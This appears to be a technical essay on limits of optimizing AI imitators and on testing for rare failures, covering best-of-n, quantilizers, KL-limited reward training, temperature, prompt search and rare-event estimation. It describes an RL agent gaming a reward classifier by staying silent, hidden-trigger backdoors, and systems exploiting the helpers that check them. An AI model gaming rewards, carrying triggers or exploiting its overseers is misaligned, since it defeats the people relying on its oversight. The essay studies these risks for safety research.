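The search methods below are ordered roughly by how much they can raise the chance of a breach, from least to most. In the examples, the imitator's chance of a breach before any optimization is $p = 10^{-9}$ per output.

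### Picking the best of many outputs

The shop's method is called *best-of-n sampling*. The reply it picks can be a breach only if at least one of the $n$ replies is, so the chance of a breach is at most

$$1-(1-p)^n \le np$$

With a million replies to choose from, that is $10^{-3}$.

The same factor limits every individual output. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that best-of-$n$ sampling returns a particular output $y$, assuming that no two outputs have the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. For $y$ to win, all $n$ draws must score no higher than $y$, but they can't all score lower:

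$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n \le n\big[F(y)-F^-(y)\big] = n\,\pi(y)$$

The inequality holds because $a^n - b^n$ equals $a-b$ times a sum of $n$ terms, each at most 1. This is the condition for a bounded shift with $k = n$, applied to outputs instead of inputs.

The chance of a breach gets close to the limit only if the scoring program ranks breaches above nearly everything else. The increase also depends on how breaches are spread across inputs. If every input has a $10^{-9}$ chance of causing a breach, the full factor can apply. In the trillion-input example, 1,000 inputs always cause a breach and the rest never do, so drawing a million outputs doesn't change the overall rate.

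Repeating the selection can remove the protection. Picking the best of ten complete runs multiplies the chance of any run by at most 10, but picking the best of ten actions at each of nine steps can multiply it by $10^9$, which raises the upper limit on the probability of a breach to 1. Beirami and colleagues note that the makers of Llama 2 trained a new model to reproduce selected outputs. If a developer does this and then selects from the new model's outputs, the factors multiply in the same way, so three rounds of picking the best of 1,000 can also multiply the chance by $10^9$.

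### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, a method that deliberately limits selection. It ranks possible actions by how useful they seem, then picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of some base distribution $\gamma$ (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The base distribution could weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them, so an imitator could supply it.

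No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. If $c(a)$ is the cost of action $a$ and is never negative, the expected cost is therefore

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

where $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. Picking from the top 10% raises the expected cost at most tenfold, and picking from the top 1% at most a hundredfold. If the cost is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, picking from the top millionth gives the same $10^{-3}$ limit as the best of a million outputs.

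*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes best-of-$n$ sampling as the naive way to build a quantilizer out of a text predictor. Taylor's version is more useful under the same limit on how much more likely any action can become. If that limit is a factor of $1/q$, the most useful policy makes the best actions $1/q$ times as likely and drops the rest, as a quantilizer does.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to choosing from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random apple is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected any of them. But the paper also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. An average-case guarantee supports trust in an imitator only on the inputs the guarantee covers. If the imitator has a 10% chance of a breach on some strange input, multiplying that chance by ten makes a breach certain.

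Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% at each of nine steps has the same problem as the best-of-ten example, because the nine factors of ten multiply to a billion.

The more common objection is that quantilizers give up too much capability. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a single draw from a good human's actions is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry problems. A quantilizer can multiply either probability by at most $1/q$. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that limiting how strongly a system optimizes would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure. That is probably right for developers who want superhuman results, but the objection is weaker for a developer who relies on the human-level ceiling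 and so has already given those results up.

A test with mild selection can also be misleading. When the system selects the best of ten outputs, the probability of a breach is at most $10^{-8}$, so a developer would almost certainly see no breaches in testing and might then deploy the system with the best of a million. *Embedded Agency* makes the general point that adversaries arising from a system's own optimization don't appear until the optimization is powerful enough.

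### Training for reward

A developer can also train the imitator further so that it produces high-scoring outputs directly. The usual safeguard is to limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original imitator to $\kappa$ *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms.

This permits much more than the previous methods do. Let $P$ be the chance of a breach after training. Sorting outputs into just two groups, breaches and everything else, can't increase the divergence, so

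$$\kappa \;\ge\; P\ln\frac{P}{p} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-p} \;\ge\; P\ln\frac{1}{p} - \ln 2$$

The last step uses the fact that $P\ln P + (1-P)\ln(1-P)$ is never below $-\ln 2$, and drops a term that is never negative. Rearranging gives

$$P \le \frac{\kappa + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

With $\kappa = 10$ and $p = 10^{-9}$, the limit is $10.69/20.72$, or about 52%. This limit is nearly tight, since a policy that commits a breach 51.6% of the time, and otherwise keeps the imitator's proportions, has a divergence of almost exactly 10.

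Best-of-$n$ sampling looks worse by this measure. Beirami and colleagues show that its divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, a formula that earlier work had treated as exact. For a million samples, that allows 12.8 nats, yet the chance of a breach can't exceed 0.1%. This is because best-of-$n$ sampling can't multiply any output's probability by more than $n$, whereas a KL limit restricts only the *average* logarithm of the factor by which probabilities grow. Reward training can therefore use nearly all of its KL allowance to make one kind of output more likely. To guarantee a breach rate of at most 0.1% with a KL limit alone, a developer would have to set the limit at about 0.013 nats.

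Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward instead of setting a hard limit. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the policy that this rewards most. For a penalty of weight $\beta$ and a reward $r$, it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $Z$ is at least 1, so no output becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, which keeps a breach below about two in 100,000. With $\beta = 0.05$ it is about 485 million, and the limit on a breach is 49%. These figures hold for the ideal policy. Real training only approaches it and doesn't inherit the limit.

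*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without a penalty, the objective depends only on expected reward, not on the original model. Training can then raise the chance of a breach to whatever level the reward favors. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert reports that the penalty is disappearing from methods for training AI agents. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and Moonshot's Kimi models K2 to K3 don't use one. Lambert adds that reward training tends to keep the model fairly close to the original anyway, because the model learns from its own outputs. This tendency doesn't limit how likely any particular output can become.

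### Close to the imitator but far from the human

Every limit so far is based on the imitator's own chance of a breach. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues ask whether an agent that stays close to an imitator also stays close to the human being imitated.

An AI trained to imitate humans doesn't have to stay at human level on every possible input. Suppose a human never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it with probability $10^{-9}$. The divergence that imitation training minimizes is then only about $10^{-9}$ nats, so the imitator is almost perfect by that measure. An agent identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the human, because the agent sometimes takes an action the human never takes.

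The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which treats every computer program that could describe the human as a possible model. Each extra bit of program length halves a model's starting weight. Each model of the human has a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then pursues the agent's reward. The twin's program needs extra bits to specify the event, the reward and the search for a plan, plus one technical quantity, for a total of $\Delta$.

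The twin starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original model's weight. Since the two have made the same predictions so far, no amount of data can have changed that ratio. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability to pursuing the reward. An agent that does so with certainty incurs a total divergence of at most

$$\Delta \ln 2$$

For $\Delta = 100$, that is about 69 nats, no matter how long the agent continues. Over a million actions, this averages about 0.00007 nats per action, which would look negligible to a developer who monitored only the average. Cohen and colleagues recommend monitoring the total.

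More training data barely helps. It can rule out a twin triggered by an event that has already happened, but there are always new events. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

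This is a serious problem for the claim that natural inputs are enough. First-time events happen without anyone searching for them. An imitator with an excellent record can still assign a tiny probability to inhuman behavior after each such event, and reward training can make that behavior nearly certain. However, the theorem doesn't show that real networks behave like the ideal imitator, and the danger it describes depends on near-maximal reward requiring harmful behavior.

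Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They trained an agent to write the teacher's lines in a conversation, while the original Mixtral wrote the student's. They rewarded the agent when another program classified the student's replies as positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network's design limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats.

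The agents learned to say nothing, because the student was often silent when the teacher was, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agents used most of their allowance in the first few turns to establish the silence. Continuing it then used almost none, because Mixtral assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies.

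GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts in pairs and rated the original Mixtral's teacher above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations under the same limit, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents.

A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the training text than from their imitator. The evidence comes from only a handful of runs, but it shows that an optimizer can find and amplify inhuman behavior that an imitator rarely produces on its own. It doesn't show reward training producing a breach, because silence is well within human ability. It also doesn't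 test the claim that reward-maximizing plans are simple, since silence happens to be simple for other reasons.

"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" proposes replacing that principle with "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". The base policy would be Cohen et al.'s online imitator, which asks for help when its models disagree but is still impractical. As long as the imitator keeps the true model of the demonstrator among its models, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so an agent close to the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator.

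In the forum discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that any plan based on imitation works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves, and that a superhuman AI would need a more direct definition of good and bad outcomes. Another replied that if past rewards are a reliable guide to a new situation, past normal behavior probably is too. The first disagreed, because people can sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if the steps along the way look nothing like what a human would do. This seems right, and it is a good reason to use something other than imitation for such tasks, but it also means that an AI built for them won't stay at human level.

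A third commenter compared the result to adversarial images, where a small permitted change can fool a network. They suggested checking that outputs look normal both token by token and in summary. A conversation full of silences would probably look strange in summary, so this check might have caught the Mixtral agents. It would catch only behavior that shows up in the summary.

### Lowering the temperature

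Developers can optimize an imitator's outputs without using a reward. They often make a text predictor more reliable by lowering its *temperature* $\tau$, which exaggerates the differences between probabilities. Software usually raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If an imitator gives three chess moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperatures near zero, the imitator almost always plays the first move.

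Lowering the temperature makes rare actions rarer at each step, but it can make a rare sequence of actions almost certain. The chess player who finds the best move half the time finds forty in a row about once in a trillion games. If the best move is also the most common choice in each position, an imitator at a temperature near zero finds all forty almost every time.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect using real chess games. They trained models to predict the next move in games played on the website Lichess by players rated below a certain cap. The training data included each game's moves and final result, but not the board or the rules. The researchers then rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

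At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model capped at 1000 was therefore roughly 500 points above the best players in its data. It matched Stockfish's first choice on 30% of moves, up from 23% at the normal temperature. Most of the gain came from a few positions in each game, where an ordinary player might blunder.

The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. Lowering the temperature acts like a majority vote, which corrects mistakes only if different players make different ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the variety of moves in common positions fell as the cap rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors.

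Abreu and colleagues found a larger effect with simulated experts. Each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, but their wrong answers varied, so the most common answer was usually correct. A model trained on their writing got over 80% right at a temperature of zero. At the normal temperature, it did about as well as an individual expert.

Zhang and colleagues prove that without a change in temperature, an ideal imitator can't beat its best expert if every expert is equally likely to answer each question, because its average score is then the average of theirs. The proof doesn't apply if experts write mostly about what they know, as a lawyer does about law. Their combined writing can then be better than any one expert's, and an imitator can outperform every expert without optimization.

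A rating of 1500 is far below that of strong human players, so none of this was a breach under the capability standard. Zhang and colleagues say that correcting errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. It is still unknown whether an imitator of the world's best players could beat them all. The gain vanished as the players in the data improved, which suggests that it couldn't, but the result might differ for a group of experts whose mistakes varied more. A developer who measures the rate of breaches at one temperature can't assume that it will be the same at another.

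### Searching for a prompt

A search over prompts can make a prompt arbitrarily more likely than it is under the ordinary distribution $D$. Keeping the best of $n$ prompts drawn from $D$ raises any prompt's probability by at most a factor of $n$, but a gradient search doesn't draw its prompts from $D$. It uses the imitator's parameters to estimate which change in wording would raise the score most, makes that change and repeats.

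Suppose the search ends after 500 steps with a string of 20 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about $10^{94}$ such strings. Even if $D$ made them all equally likely, the search has made one of them about $10^{94}$ times as likely as it was under $D$. If $D$ would never produce the string, the factor is infinite. Taking only 500 steps doesn't limit the factor to 500, because each step builds on the last instead of drawing a fresh prompt.

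With an average breach rate of $10^{-9}$, a breach could therefore still be certain on the prompt that the search finds. Only a worst-case guarantee, or a budgeted guarantee that covers this search, would rule that out. Even with a worst-case limit of $10^{-9}$ on each output, picking the best of a million outputs could raise the chance of a breach to about $10^{-3}$.

The average can't exclude a breach, but a gradient search won't necessarily find one. A developer can keep the average relevant by restricting the program to prompts drawn from ordinary use.

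### Designs that push one system to exploit another

The scoring program in these examples is often itself a learned model with weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* subjectively rates several designs by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the "helper" that trains or checks it.

| Design | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
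|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training on a learned model of human preferences | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the main system | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeated amplification of an imitator | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In the first two designs, exploiting the helper's mistakes earns reward. The nearest equivalent in plain imitation is fitting the demonstrations too closely, which FAR.AI considers relatively benign.

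*Repeated amplification* builds on the proposal to let an imitator send questions to copies of itself. A developer trains a new imitator to give the copies' combined answer directly, then repeats the process with the new imitator. If each answer draws on ten copies, then after six rounds one answer represents a million answers from the first imitator. The final system exceeds human level by design, so a human-level ceiling could apply only to the small steps, which involve questions that people may never have asked one another.

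Tools that only inspect a system can also create selection pressure if developers respond to a bad result by adjusting the training and trying again. Suppose a check wrongly passes an unsafe model 1% of the time. If a developer tests 100 unsafe versions and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is about 63%.

### Training on what the search produces

In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that a powerful system subjects itself to optimization that produces unusual inputs. Christiano replied that developers can train on those inputs, and on new ones as the optimization produces them. He expected the total shortfall over time to stay limited.

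For an imitator, this means showing the search's prompts to the demonstrator. If a gradient search finds a string of gibberish that earns a high score, the demonstrator would probably respond by asking what the sender meant. Once the imitator is trained to respond the same way, that string no longer earns a high score. The developer then has to repeat the search on the retrained imitator because a different string may work, much as new attackers kept finding ways to beat KataGo.

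Christiano recognized that the reply fails when even a small number of mistakes is too many. Suppose that training on the search's inputs limits an imitator to 20 breaches over its lifetime. The total risk of irreversible harm is about 0.2% if each breach has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing it, but about 88% if each has a one-in-ten chance.

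## What testing, training and proof can establish about rare inputs

A limit on breaches gives little assurance unless a developer can show that the imitator meets it. The easiest evidence to collect is a long run of tests without a breach.

### Counting clean tests

Suppose the imitator's average chance of a breach on inputs from $D$ is $p$. The chance that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is $3/n$, this is

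$$\left(1-\frac{3}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

If $n$ tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate $p$ is about $3/n$, because any higher $p$ would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. A limit of $10^{-9}$ therefore requires three billion tests. A system that handles a trillion requests a year needs a limit of $10^{-14}$, which requires 300 trillion tests, or 300 years of its traffic.

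Under a $k$-fold shift, the limit weakens to $3k/n$, so even after three billion clean tests, a millionfold shift could still raise the chance of a breach to one in a thousand. Clean tests on random inputs put no useful limit on the worst case. If only one of the trillion inputs in the earlier example were bad, three billion tests would miss it 99.7% of the time, but anyone who typed it would get a breach.

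An experiment with two concentric spheres shows that a network can pass a very large random test and still make errors. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, placed the spheres in 500 dimensions and trained a network on 50 million random points to tell which sphere a point was on. The network then made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. But the researchers found errors by starting from an ordinary point and moving it along its sphere in whatever direction most increased the network's error. On the inner sphere, which has a radius of 1, the nearest error they found was on average only 0.18 from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

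The network with the ellipsoidal boundary was simpler, so the researchers could read its flaws from its parameters. The boundary was wrong along 325 of its 500 axes, but these flaws nearly always cancel out on a random point, so the researchers estimated an error rate of about $10^{-20}$. This network fails the worst-case guarantee but would satisfy almost any average-case one, although nobody could confirm such a low error rate by counting errors on random points.

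This network learned a perfect boundary when it received new points throughout training instead of reusing the same million. In another run, the researchers started it with a perfect boundary and kept training. Its average score improved, but errors reappeared within 1,000 steps.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on this problem, rare errors must lie close to most points. If a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong in $m$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

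$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.27 for one in a billion. Making errors ten million times rarer moves them less than three times as far away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the theorem is a warning about geometry and doesn't prove that robustness is impossible for real images, which aren't spread evenly over a sphere. Neither is text.

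### Training on the failures that testers find

A developer can pay people to search for inputs that make a model fail, then train the model on what they find. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). One language model continued short stories by a sentence, and a second model, the filter, was trained to reject sentences in which a character got hurt. A failure was an injury that the filter let through. The filter learned from human labels rather than by imitating human writing, so the results apply to imitators only by analogy.

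The researchers made the filter so strict that it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, which barely affected how readers rated the stories. They then trained it on failures from three kinds of attack: examples contractors wrote by hand, GPT-3 paraphrases of those examples, and examples contractors wrote with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

| | Before adversarial training | After |
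|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in about 100,000 random test cases | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

On random cases, the final filter let through about three injuries for every 100,000 sentences it accepted, compared with about 2,400 per 100,000 with no filter. But a contractor could find a failure in under an hour. One researcher judged the remaining failures milder on average, based on ten examples per filter, but the researchers could still construct more serious ones.

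Random testing couldn't detect any improvement, since the best and worst filters differed by a single missed injury. Redwood estimated that finding one failure in the original filter would cost about \$10,000 by labeling random examples and about \$8 with the tool. At the same price per label, three billion tests would cost about a billion dollars.

Developers have since achieved much larger gains. The UK AI Security Institute measured a rise from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, or about 42-fold. Redwood's increase was twofold, although the tasks and defenses were different. Results like these can support a budgeted guarantee with a larger budget, but not a worst-case guarantee.

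Christiano thinks testers will always miss some failures, because nature is far more complex than any training procedure. A failure on the headline from 2030 would be one of them.

One of his suggestions is to let testers change the model's internal computation as well as its inputs. If an imitator has an internal signal that means "this headline has appeared", a tester could switch the signal on without knowing the headline. It is difficult to decide which changes to allow, because a tester who can change anything can make any model misbehave, even one that no real input would cause to misbehave.

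### Estimating the chance of a breach nobody has seen

For a single known input, researchers can already estimate probabilities too small for plain sampling to measure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses a model partway through many replies, copies the replies that seem to be heading toward the rare outcome and drops some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the estimate stays correct on average. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished replies seem to be heading toward the rare outcome, and the method turns them into 500 copies. Together the copies still carry 1% of the total weight, so each carries 1/50,000 of it.

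This method estimates $b(x)$ for one input $x$, so it doesn't help when nobody knows which inputs to worry about. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the harder problem of rare inputs by generating random inputs for three small language models and estimating how often a particular word or piece of a word would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities, which they measured with about four billion runs, lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, but each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

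The better methods searched for inputs that produced the word, then weighted each input to correct for the search. If the search generates an input a million times as often as the original distribution does, that input counts for one-millionth as much. These methods work only if the search finds such inputs, so they would miss the prime-factor trigger. Another method split the model's internal state on each input into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, turning 65,000 observations into about four billion artificial ones. It needs no example of the rare output, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

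In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the searches often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs, while recombination tended to overestimate. Their method approaches the rare output through a series of easier steps. For example, nine steps that each succeed a tenth of the time give $10^{-9}$. This method was often the most accurate when they penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, but recombination could do better when they penalized underestimates heavily. A developer worried about irreversible harm should probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate. All the tests used models with at most four layers.

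The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads, wants to estimate the risk of catastrophic failures that testing has never found. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes treating a team of testers as a process that produces inputs and estimating the chance that it produces a catastrophic one. Such an estimate would be evidence for a budgeted guarantee. If each attempt has a $10^{-15}$ chance of causing a breach, a million attempts have at most a $10^{-9}$ chance, and the developer can know this without running a million tests.

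The estimate has to come from the network's structure. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability $10^{-6}$, so the chance of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas observing all three together would take about $10^{18}$.

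This estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. If the same inputs always satisfied all three, the true probability would be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher. The network's structure might reveal some correlations between the conditions, but others exist only in the world. For instance, strange wording and urgent requests for money may appear together because fraudsters write both.

ARC has made progress on untrained networks, whose weights are random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that calculates how the distribution of internal values changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was sometimes as accurate as sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. It also sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$ to within 30% of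 their true value, where $N$ is the number of samples that could be drawn with the same computation. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on its methods for random networks.

Trained networks are much harder to analyze. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC thinks it more or less understands one with 32 parameters but has failed to fully understand one with 432, and large language models have billions. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists trained networks, networks that an adversary has chosen and real-world input distributions among the open problems.

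In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks most computational behavior probably has an explanation, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior through training. The goal still seems worth pursuing, because ARC's approach does not assume that unseen behavior resembles the behavior already seen. Clean tests are weak evidence because they rely on that assumption. *ARC's research agenda* quotes the researcher Michael Winer's rule never to make it.

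A rough estimate of the probability of a breach might be enough. ARC points out that catastrophic actions are complex, so a system is very unlikely to take one at random. The same is true of breaches that require superhuman skill. An imitator that could produce a superhuman plan only by luck might do so with probability far below $10^{-100}$, while one with a hidden trigger might do so with probability $10^{-15}$. We could still tell them apart with an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a billion.

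ARC's proposal would not detect every trigger. If testers generate random numbers several hundred digits long, their chance of hitting the right primes is so small that even a perfect estimate of it would look like zero. The proposal also needs a program that recognizes catastrophic outputs, and ARC says it doesn't know how to build one with the required properties.

### Proving that no bad input exists

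A mathematical proof could rule out such triggers. If an imitator has the prime-factor trigger, the statement that it never commits a breach is false, so no valid proof of it exists. A developer who insisted on a proof would therefore be safe without finding the primes.

One obstacle to proving a property for every input is the size of the networks, since a proof may have to account for an enormous number of internal interactions. Christiano thinks this may be manageable if developers train a network to be easy to verify and the network satisfies the property by a wide margin.

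A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. Researchers can prove that small changes to an image won't alter a classifier's answer, because "the same answer as before" is easy to define. For the human-level ceiling, they would have to define which outputs breach it on every possible input. That requires a formula for what the demonstrator would do, under the demonstrator standard, or for what, say, a hundred professionals could do in thirty days, under the capability standard. Nobody has either formula, and better theorem-proving software won't provide one.

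Christiano suggested using a slow, careful model of the human as the specification. This model could be far too slow for everyday use, since the developer would need it only for the proof. But the proof would establish only that the imitator matches the model, so if the model behaves badly on a strange input, the imitator will too.

Developers can already guarantee some simpler properties. For example, an ordinary program can block any payment to an account that isn't on an approved list, whatever the imitator writes. This guarantee holds on every input and requires no theory of the network. The block can lower $h$, the chance that irreversible harm follows a breach, but it doesn't prevent breaches. It also stops the imitator from paying a legitimate new supplier until someone adds the account.

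### Allowing fewer inputs

A developer can also make the worst case checkable by limiting the imitator to short inputs. A 20-bit message has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible values. At one minute each, checking them all would take about 17,500 hours, which nine people could do in a year. With 30 bits, the same check would take one person about 9,000 years of work.

William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, discussed this idea, called *low-bandwidth oversight*, in a 2018 account of Christiano's plans. The method splits a large task into many small questions, and whoever answers each one sees only a short message. An attacker then has far fewer possible messages to use for manipulation, and people can examine those messages in advance.

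A 20-bit input can hold only two words from a list of 1,024, or roughly four letters. A customer's email would have to be split into pieces, and nobody knows whether pieces that small can preserve what a human reader would understand from the whole. The imitator must also retain nothing from one message when processing the next. If it retains even one earlier message, its input is 40 bits long and has about a trillion possible values.

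Checking every input also removes much of the reason to use an imitator. Once people have approved an answer to each of the million messages, they can look the answers up in a table, so the imitator has only saved them the work of writing the answers. And the whole system could still exceed human ability even if no single answer does, because it combines so many answers.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

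Removing a subject from the training data makes it harder for any input to bring out skill in that subject. The developer doesn't have to restrict the inputs or find the dangerous ones first. Removal could also leave an imitator further below human level in that subject.

The Chinese AI company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, removing material about cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Kimi is not a pure imitator, so part of its skill may come from reward training. It may also have derived some attacks from ordinary programming knowledge, which an imitator might do too.

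Removing more knowledge would make a model less useful. Someone who tests a company's defenses needs the same knowledge as an attacker, and a model that knew too little about programming to attack software would be little help in writing it. Removing only a narrow subject preserves more of the model's usefulness but may also achieve less. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment with 5,000 simulated experts, leaving out one expert's cluster of facts would eliminate only 0.04% of the pairs of clusters that a model could combine.

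Users can also put missing knowledge back. They can paste a hacking manual into the prompt, and an imitator that reads well may be able to follow it. If the developer has released the weights, anyone can train the model on the missing material.
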